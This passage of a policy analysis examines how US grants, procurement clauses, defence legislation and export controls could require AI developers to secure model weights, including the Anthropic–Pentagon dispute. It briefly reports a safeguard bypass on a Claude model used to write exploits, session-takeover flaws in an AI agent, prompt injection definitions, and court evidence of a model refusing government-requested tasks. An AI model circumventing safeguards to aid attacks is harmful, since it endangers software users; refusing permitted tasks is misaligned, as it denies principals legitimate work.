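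Most security conditions, such as a duty to lock a freezer, don't require anyone to express a belief, so they are fairly safe from this objection. The Supreme Court also unanimously upheld a much broader funding condition in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). That condition let the government cut off most federal money to a university if any part of it, such as the law school, refused military recruiters the same access as other employers. The court reasoned that the law regulated what universities did, and that Congress could have required that access directly. By the same reasoning, applying biosafety rules to privately funded experiments at an NIH-funded university should be defensible. A condition that stopped scientists from publishing unclassified results of private research would be much harder to defend.

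### Harvard and the right procedure

An agency can also lose in court because of how it withdrew the money. In 2025 the Trump administration froze and then terminated research grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands to change its governance, admissions and handling of protests. The administration accused Harvard of tolerating antisemitism. Civil rights law allows an agency to cut funding for discrimination, but the agency must first try to secure voluntary compliance, hold a hearing, make findings and report to Congress.

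Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Boston, ruled in September 2025 that the cuts were illegal retaliation. She found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026). Her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion, and payments have resumed.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 5 October 2026, its lawyer, Michael Velchik, argued mainly that Harvard's dispute over payments under terminated grants belonged instead in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for money against the government. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the university's constitutional and civil rights claims did not depend on the terms of its grants. One of the three judges, Sandra Lynch, was sceptical of the government's conduct. "There was no investigation,"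 she said, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*. By late November the court had not announced a decision.

The choice of court matters a great deal to a laboratory because the Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a grant, and the scientists may have left by the time it rules. In August 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that many challenges to terminated grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. On 16 November 2026 it declined to hear *Trump v. Thakur*, leaving in place an order that protects some researchers whose grants were cut because of the viewpoint they expressed. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) concludes that, at least in the western states, free speech claims can go to an ordinary district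 court but contractual claims can't.

A university that lost a grant over an unlocked virus store would probably have a contractual claim, though likely a weak one if the agency had followed section 200.208. The agency would then have a written term, a record of the breach and proof that it had given the university a chance to fix the problem. In the Harvard case, by contrast, the government had not completed the steps that civil rights law requires.

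### A proposal to make grants easier to end

On 29 May 2026, the White House budget office, OMB, and 41 other agencies published a proposal to rewrite the federal grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* reports that agencies would have to write every discretionary grant so that they could terminate it for convenience. They could also suspend any award for up to 90 days if they thought it in their interest. Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* adds that recipients could not use federal funds to work with countries of concern or entities those countries own or control.

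Senate Democrats argue that OMB has no authority to issue the proposed rules, because the existing ones are officially guidance and the new ones would bind recipients directly. Congress has barred OMB from finalising the proposal before 12 December. But *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Inside Higher Ed, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 100 organisations say several agencies are already trying to adopt parts of the proposal themselves. Courts may also be an obstacle. *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (Ferrarin, 2026) reported on 3 December that an appeals court had refused to suspend a judgment that effectively stops the administration from ending existing grants solely because they don't fit the president's current priorities.

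A 90-day suspension would give an agency time to investigate if it learned that a laboratory had lost track of a dangerous sample. Termination for convenience is harder to justify on security grounds, because an agency can already end a grant when the recipient breaks its terms. It would mostly help the agency end grants to universities that had complied. A university that could lose its grant at any time, however well it guarded its laboratories, would have less reason to pay for better security.

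## What do federal contracts already require of AI developers?

On 18 December 2025 Congress ordered the Defense Department to develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for AI and then make its AI suppliers follow it. The order is section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law on defence policy. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

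### Section 1513 and its missing framework

The law applies to any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under a contract or other agreement. It covers each AI system the department acquires, along with its source code, training data and "numerical parameters (including model weights)". Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

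The statute's list of threats includes "insider threat risks", "counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", "adversarial tampering" and the "unintended exposure or theft of artificial intelligence systems or data". Data poisoning means corrupting the material a model learns from. The department must give priority to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. For these systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the networks the government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons.

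That is a high standard for a commercial software company. But the department must also tailor its rules narrowly to what each supplier does and weigh the rules' benefits against how much they would slow AI development, so an official who wanted a mild framework could also find support in the text.

It is unclear what the law covers when the department buys access to a model without receiving a copy. If the Air Force pays for a year's use of a chatbot, it has arguably "acquired" an AI system. The framework could then cover the developer's main copy of the weights, which also serves ordinary customers. The developer could argue that it sold only a service. On either reading, the law doesn't cover a model that the developer uses internally and has never sold to the department, even if it is the company's most capable model.

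Section 1513 will not bind any supplier until the Secretary of Defense amends the DFARS, the department's purchasing rules, or takes "other similar action". Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) notes that the law sets a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress update to Congress, but none for the framework or the contract requirements. Almost a year after the law passed, neither the framework nor the update appears to be public.

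Section 1512 of the same law gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a cybersecurity policy for all its own AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must cover attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, and model extraction, in which an attacker rebuilds a model by questioning it many times. The department also had to report to the armed services committees by 31 August on gaps in its security and any extra legal powers it needed. These duties fall on officials, but the policy's standards for testing and auditing will probably influence what officials ask of suppliers.

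Other parts of the law affect AI security less directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on the department's use of AI from DeepSeek and from countries such as China and Russia, with case-by-case waivers. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile governments. Developers don't have to follow the guidance unless a contract requires them to.

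### An extension of a suspended programme

Congress requires the department's new framework to be, as far as feasible, "an extension or augmentation" of existing cybersecurity programmes, and the law names CMMC, the certification programme for defence suppliers. This was a reasonable plan in January 2026, because a developer could have met the 110 requirements of the NIST standard plus some extra ones for AI, and an assessor could have checked them together.

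In July the department suspended CMMC's outside and government assessments. It can still add AI requirements to its contracts, but for now developers would mostly have to assess themselves. The suspension matters most for Level 3, the strictest level, because it came closest to the protection Congress wanted for the most capable models.

Despite the suspension, the department can still send its own assessors, and the words "other similar action" seem to allow it to write a separate AI clause. Outside assessors would have had to certify tens of thousands of companies under CMMC, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A shortage of assessors is therefore a weaker reason not to inspect those few, though staff who understand AI systems may be hard to find.

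CMMC would be an awkward basis for protecting weights even if the department revived it. It applies to the computers that hold federal information, mainly CUI. If a developer trains a commercial model with its own money, the weights are generally not CUI. An assessor could approve the network that holds the Pentagon's documents without looking at the one that holds the weights. To extend CMMC to AI, the department would have to change what the programme protects as well as add controls.

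AI developers that hold CUI already have much the same duties as a machine shop that holds Air Force drawings. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* warns that customers' data can appear in prompts, answers and logs. A developer may also receive CUI through a proposal or a support request, even if its model runs entirely on the customer's computers.

Two proposed rules could affect more developers. According to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), the proposed government-wide rule on controlled unclassified information (CUI) would cover commercial contracts, except those for off-the-shelf items, and would use the third revision of the NIST standard. The Defense Department's proposal on foreign ownership would give suppliers three business days to report a change that might put them under foreign influence. The proposal generally exempts commercial services,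 so a developer with foreign investors could sell the Pentagon an ordinary chatbot without disclosing them, unless a designated official decided that the contract involved sensitive data or systems.

### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, has moved much faster. In August 2025 it added Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts (FedScoop, *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*). Seven months later it published a draft AI clause for those contracts.

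The March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was very broad. It would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a task because of the developer's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft came soon after agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over similar wording. The draft would also have banned foreign AI, including foreign components. Read literally, this ban could have put a developer in breach of contract for using a small piece of software written in Canada.

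Companies objected, and GSA extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and issued the final text on 28 September. The table compares the versions.

| | March draft | June draft | Text in force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Large language models (LLMs) that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
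| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | A duty to "maximize" the use of American systems | A similar duty to favour American systems |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | The same principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Subcontractors | The contractor answers for whoever provides the AI | A separate clause for each of four roles, such as developer or operator | Duties pass to firms that do AI work and handle government data |
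| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Any incident affecting a contractor that handles government data | Incidents affecting the LLM that may also affect government data |

The June draft also dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The draft exempted models built into common products such as word processors. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) predicted disputes about the scope of such exceptions.

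The "material feature" test in the final text narrows the clause further. The clause applies if an agency buys a chatbot, but it normally doesn't apply if the agency hires an accounting firm whose staff use a chatbot to tidy their notes, because the agency is buying an audit.

### The text in force

GSA issued the final clause (552.239-7001) as a "class deviation", an authorised departure from its normal purchasing rules, so it could take effect before formal rulemaking. In mid-November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described the rulemaking as a separate process.

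The clause goes into new GSA solicitations. The rules attached to Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026) allow a contracting officer to add it to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the contractor gets something in return. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in an update scheduled for 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

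The main duties concern the government's data, which includes what officials type into the model and what it writes back. MeriTalk reports that a contractor must generally keep this data at agreed premises or in cloud services approved under FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting them. The contractor must "logically segregate" the data, meaning software must keep it separate from other customers' data even on a shared machine. The contractor can't train models on the data without permission and must normally delete it when the contract ends.

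A contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until it resolves the incident. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that the contractor must preserve evidence for 90 days. The 72-hour and 90-day periods match those in the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause. The contractor must also report any material violation of the GSA clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. An incident report already sent under FedRAMP can count if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets a copy at the same time.

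The contractor must also give 30 days' notice before it replaces the model. If a change weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful, the contractor has seven days to tell the government (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). These terms should help an agency that has tested one version of a model and doesn't want it replaced without warning.

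GSA can suspend use of the model at any time and reserves the right to run its own automated tests. If it terminates an order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the order's value.

The clause is more precise about incidents and deadlines than much of the Los Alamos contract. Its duty to safeguard data is less precise, and much of the substance of that duty probably comes from FedRAMP's controls. GSA will depend heavily on FedRAMP assessments and on what contractors report, because tests of bias or truthfulness won't show whether a contractor's employee can read an agency's prompts.

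### Duties that follow the data

Many agencies buy AI through a cloud company or another intermediary, so the developer may be a supplier to the contractor. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews told GSA over the summer that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely follows that principle. Mondaq (2026) reports that the contractor must pass the duties on to a subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the AI, but only to the extent that the subcontractor handles government data.

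Suppose a developer licenses a model to a cloud company, which runs it on its own machines for the Energy Department. If the developer never sees the department's prompts or the model's answers, it may have no duties under the clause, even though it trained the model and keeps the original weights. The cloud company would still have to use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and would need the developer to warn it about changes to the model.

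This is a reasonable way to protect an agency's documents, and it spares small software suppliers from duties unrelated to their work. But the copy of a model stored with the government's files may then be the best protected, because the contract doesn't cover the developer's other copies.

The clause does cover one kind of weights, those of a model that the contractor fine-tunes (trains further on specialised material) for the government. The contractor must reserve this version, a "Custom Development", for the government and, unless told otherwise, delete its weights when the contract ends. The underlying model still belongs to its developer, which can sell it to anyone.

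### From an executive order to a contract template

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB turned these principles into purchasing instructions in memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December, a week before section 1513 became law.

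OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must include the principles in new LLM contracts and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that the memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them anyway.

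The Defense Department issued its three contract templates on 20 October 2026. One helps officials decide what documents to request, another provides wording for solicitations, and the third provides terms for the contract. Vendors may have to explain how they trained and tested the model or how they filter its answers. MeriTalk reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer seems to break the principles. Officials can adapt the wording to each purchase, but compliance with the order and the memorandum is mandatory.

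The templates treat these terms as material, which could help the government terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It might also support a suit under the False Claims Act.

The principles went from an executive order to Pentagon contract language in 15 months, and from OMB's memorandum to the templates in about ten. The Pentagon has still not published a security framework under section 1513 after nearly 12 months. An administration can evidently get new terms into AI contracts quickly when it cares enough and sets a deadline.

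The comparison is a little unfair to the officials working on security, who must consult industry and academia and write standards that would hold up against skilled attackers. A requirement to be "neutral" is much quicker to write, partly because it leaves so much undecided. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about GSA's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", telling FedScoop (*‘Hallelujah’*) that different people could understand "ideological content" very differently.

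By then, GSA had removed most of the language on bias from its own clause, though contractors may still have to supply documents about how they test for bias. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is". The Pentagon issued its templates three weeks later. A developer that sells to both may therefore have to satisfy two versions of the same policy.

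### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

Several developers also let the government test their models under agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. These gave the centre access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 its staff found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them.

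This testing can be more thorough than anything in the GSA clause, because the testers are specialists and may see a model before any agency buys it. But the developer takes part voluntarily. If it stopped, a contracting officer could withhold payment only if an agency had made the testing a term of a contract. The tests also focus on what a model can do and how people might misuse it, so they reveal little about whether someone could steal the weights.

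On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on how the companies should police themselves. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could examine how a company guards its model weights, which the GSA clause doesn't require anyone to do. Whether this improves security depends on the audit's scope and on what the company does with the findings.

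### Who protects the weights?

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to an agency through a FedRAMP-approved cloud. The developer keeps another copy of the chatbot's weights on a research cluster in its own building, where there is no government data. A thief copies the weights from the cluster.

The developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft under the GSA clause, because although the agency uses the stolen model, the theft doesn't obviously threaten the agency's data. A cautious lawyer might still advise reporting it, because the thief could study the weights to find ways of attacking the agency's chatbot. The June draft would have made the duty clearer, since it covered any incident affecting a contractor that handled government data. GSA narrowed that wording to spare companies from reporting events unrelated to the government's data, and probably excluded this theft by doing so.

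The Pentagon's cybersecurity clause wouldn't apply either, because the cluster holds no CUI. M-26-04 is irrelevant because the model's answers haven't changed. If the thief had taken the weights from the government's cloud, the developer would have had duties under the GSA clause, because that system also holds the agency's prompts. Thieves would presumably target the research cluster, where these duties don't apply.

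The table shows what each instrument protects. The protections in its last two columns that are already binding are by-products of protecting government information or model versions made for the government. Only the section 1513 framework would require a developer to protect its own weights for their own value, and the Pentagon has not put that framework into contracts. Individual defence agreements may contain stricter terms that are not public.

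| Instrument | Government data | Delivered system | Developer's model weights | Developer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 framework (not yet in contracts) | Planned | Planned | Planned, for systems the Pentagon acquires | Planned |
| Section 1512 policy (binds the Pentagon) | Yes | Yes | Only models in defence use | No |
| DFARS clause 7012 and NIST SP 800-171 | CUI | If it holds CUI | Only on systems that hold CUI | Only where the company keeps CUI |
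| Facility clearance | Classified information | If classified | Only if classified or stored with classified information | Cleared sites |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Yes | Partly, through tests and notice of changes | Only versions fine-tuned for the government, or copies stored with its data | Only where the company keeps government data |
| M-26-04 and the defence templates | No | Accuracy and neutrality, not security | No | No |
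| NSA guidance under section 6601 | Not its main purpose | Advice only | Advice only | Advice at most |
| CAISI testing agreements (voluntary) | No | Yes, through tests | No | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |

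## How much leverage does the government have over AI developers?

If the Pentagon made guarding model weights a condition of buying a chatbot, the developer could refuse and give up the sale. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, would find it much harder to refuse a security term. The table compares Triad's position with Anthropic's. Anthropic's finances and dealings with the government are unusually well documented because it sold shares to the public and sued the Defense Department in 2026.

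| | Triad at Los Alamos | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the site | The Energy Department | Anthropic and the companies that rent it computers |
| Income from government contracts | Nearly all | Less than 1 percent |
| Position if it walks away | It has no other laboratory to run | It keeps its models and its other customers |
| Government's alternatives | Another operator, after a long competition | Rival developers with similar models |
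| Holders of the expertise | Laboratory staff, who mostly stay when the operator changes | Anthropic's own staff |

Ownership matters most if a dispute ends the contract. The Energy Department can dismiss Triad and keep the plutonium, the buildings and most of the scientists. If the Pentagon dismisses Anthropic, it loses the use of Claude, while Anthropic keeps the weights and the people who know how to make the next model.

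The government also understands the product less well than the developers do. Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, points out that agencies' purchasing staff generally can't assess a cutting-edge model on their own. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has specialists who can, and it had reported more than 40 assessments by May 2026.

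The government can change AI suppliers quickly, which gives it an advantage over developers that it lacks at the laboratories. NNSA took about three years to replace the operator of Y-12. In June 2026, less than four months after its break with Anthropic, the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). The figure comes from the department, which had an interest in showing that it could manage without Claude.

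### What a $200 million award is worth

In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each. The table compares that maximum with Anthropic's revenue. The 2025 figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, the 12-month figure from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the quarterly figure from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The 2026 results are presumably unaudited, as interim figures normally are.

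| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% |
| 12 months to September 2026 | About $35 billion | 0.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $67.8 billion | 0.3% |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million about every 26 hours. Even these shares overstate the award's value, because they are based on the department spending the whole ceiling in one year. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government agency contracts brought in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to the company's prospectus. If that figure is for 2025, agencies paid the company less than $46 million.

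The $200 million award mattered much more when the department made it, equalling about 17 percent of Anthropic's $1.16 billion revenue for the first half of 2025. A contract that looks large when an agency signs it can become a trivial share of a fast-growing company's revenue before it expires.

The fee at stake under Appendix O was a similarly small share of the weapons laboratories' budgets, but the contractor also risked losing the laboratories altogether. A developer that loses a $200 million award still has the rest of its business.

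The government's leverage over the other developers varies. Google's parent company has annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so its government AI award is barely noticeable. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which said in its listing documents that strong relationships with government agencies were critical to its business. A threat to SpaceX's launch contracts would put far more pressure on xAI than a threat to xAI's AI award.

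### What else a developer could lose

The government controls developers' access to classified networks as well as their revenue from agencies. Developers with access gain experience and contacts that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on those networks. Approval for such work may also reassure other cautious customers, such as banks.

The figure of less than 1 percent presumably leaves out sales to private firms that use Claude in their work for the government. Tillipman notes that cloud platforms, resellers and other service providers build frontier models into what they sell to agencies. If the government bars contractors from using a model in that work, the developer loses those sales too.

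A broader ban could reach the developer's suppliers. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft. All three are defence contractors. If the government could make them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, it could threaten Anthropic's access to the computers it uses to train and run its models.

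In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the government's view of the company could affect its relationships with commercial customers and partners. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but Anthropic already had some experience of this one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out

The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024 and later got into a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the model. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted a contract that permitted all lawful uses, much like the wording GSA put in its first draft clause and later dropped.

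Anthropic argued that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, according to Judge Rita Lin's summary in the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The department argued that it could not let a supplier decide which lawful military operations its software would support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, later defended the department's view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the department depends on.

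The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they were removing Anthropic from the government's supply chain. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), over the next few days they ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

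On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), a 2018 law on threats hidden in the technology the government buys. To use this power immediately, he had to find that the matter was urgent, that national security required removing Claude and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in defence work. It also designated Anthropic under section 3252 of title 10, an older law that covers only the military. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the sequence.

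### The courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, one in California and one in Washington, D.C. On 26 March, Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

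Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that this did not describe an American company openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

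On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law did not require a malicious motive.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes evidence that Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a defence system failing when it was needed. He rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for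 refusing a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the majority's reading would let a defence secretary threaten any contractor that refused his demands. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is also critical. It notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery.

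On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that American companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

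Courts rarely grant requests to rehear a case, but the request in Anthropic's case has a better chance than most. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings for the executive branch, and expects the court to rehear this one. By early December, the court had not announced a decision.

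Both rulings stand for now. Lin's order protects Anthropic from the broader restrictions, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the exclusion as binding, which includes finding out where their suppliers use Claude.

### What exclusion cost

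Anthropic told the court it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. But its total revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when the dispute broke out, to $17 billion in the third. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

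The company might have grown faster without the dispute, so these figures don't disprove its claim. They also don't show what total exclusion would cost, because Lin blocked the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic before it could much reduce the company's supply of computing power. That ban lasted less than a month, and the exclusion still in force is much narrower.

### Would a developer refuse a security clause?

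Anthropic gave up its defence work rather than accept the department's terms, and it kept to that decision even after the government threatened it with much more than the loss of a contract. This shows that at least one developer will refuse a term it considers wrong in principle.

But security clauses are less likely to raise a question of principle. Anthropic objected to what the government might do with Claude, whereas a clause on model weights would restrict what Anthropic did at its own sites, and the company already wants to keep its weights from thieves and competitors. It might object to the cost, to any delay to its research, or to inspectors seeing work unrelated to the government. It would probably not accept much of any of these for less than 1 percent of its revenue, but it could negotiate over them, which it would not do over autonomous weapons.

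The case also makes declining a contract riskier. A company could previously assume that if it refused a term, it would lose the sale and perhaps some goodwill. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, if the refusal affects how a product works, the government may also exclude the product from other contractors' defence work. A developer weighing a security clause would have to consider whether the government might respond to a refusal the same way.

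FASCSA arguably fits poor security better than Anthropic's conduct. If a developer guards its systems badly, a foreign spy could sabotage a model that the military uses, which is close to the danger Henderson thought Congress had in mind. The law would be less useful for protecting a model that the developer has never sold to the government.

In either case, exclusion protects the government from the product but doesn't protect the model weights. After the Pentagon removed Claude from its networks, Anthropic still had every copy of its models at its own sites, and the department had less say over how the company guarded them. NIH has the same problem when it ends a grant and the grantee still has the virus in storage.

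### The Fable 5 export controls

The government used a different power, export controls, to get security commitments from Anthropic in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before it could share Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5, with any foreign national, including those it employed.

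Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's own tests suggested that less capable models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter saying the threat was overstated.

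Commerce lifted the controls almost 20 days later. Anthropic had by then deployed a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and CAISI had judged the safeguard "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also agreed to:

- give the government access to frontier models before release
- share information quickly about new ways around its safeguards
- report malicious activity
- set aside computing for joint research
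- work towards a security standard for the whole industry

Export controls worked faster than the contract dispute because Anthropic could not escape them by giving up government business. The controls threatened its sales of two important models to all customers, and a violation could have led to criminal charges. The Pentagon had mainly threatened a small part of Anthropic's income, at least after Lin blocked the broader measures.

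The comparison is imperfect because the government also asked for less. Anthropic had been giving CAISI early access to its models since 2024 and had its own reasons to fix the safeguards. Most of the commitments concerned misuse of its models, and none of those Spencer Fane lists required Anthropic to better protect its model weights from theft. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have accepted stricter guards or outside inspections as readily.

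The controls were also crude. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost a service with almost no warning. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it did not specify which changes would count. A contract with a fixed standard, a deadline and a modest penalty would be easier for a company to plan around.

### Can procurement make voluntary standards binding?

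On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 controls, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The government invites developers to give it up to 30 days' access to those models before other trusted partners get them. The order's testing section cannot be used to create a licensing system.

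Tillipman argues that agencies could make the tests compulsory in practice by building them into purchasing. The simplest way would be for Congress to write the requirement itself, as it did when it told agencies to buy technology that disabled people could use. Many suppliers then found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to make a separate version for the government. The White House could also act without Congress, as it did with the "unbiased AI principles", which went from an executive order to an Energy Department contract clause in less than a year.

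Individual buyers could do much the same without any new rule. Suppose the Army is choosing between two chatbots of similar quality and gives extra credit for government testing. If one developer takes the tests, the other can skip them but will probably lose the contract. Once both take the tests, the Army can make testing a minimum requirement without losing a bidder. The main contractor on a larger project can ask the same of its suppliers, so the condition can also apply to developers that never deal with the government directly.

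FedRAMP, the programme for vetting cloud services, supports this argument. It began as guidance from OMB, became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to agencies, and was later written into law. Tillipman's other main example, CMMC, is now weaker evidence, because the Pentagon suspended its outside assessments three weeks after her essay appeared. A voluntary standard can therefore become a requirement, and the government can then relax it when suppliers complain about the cost.

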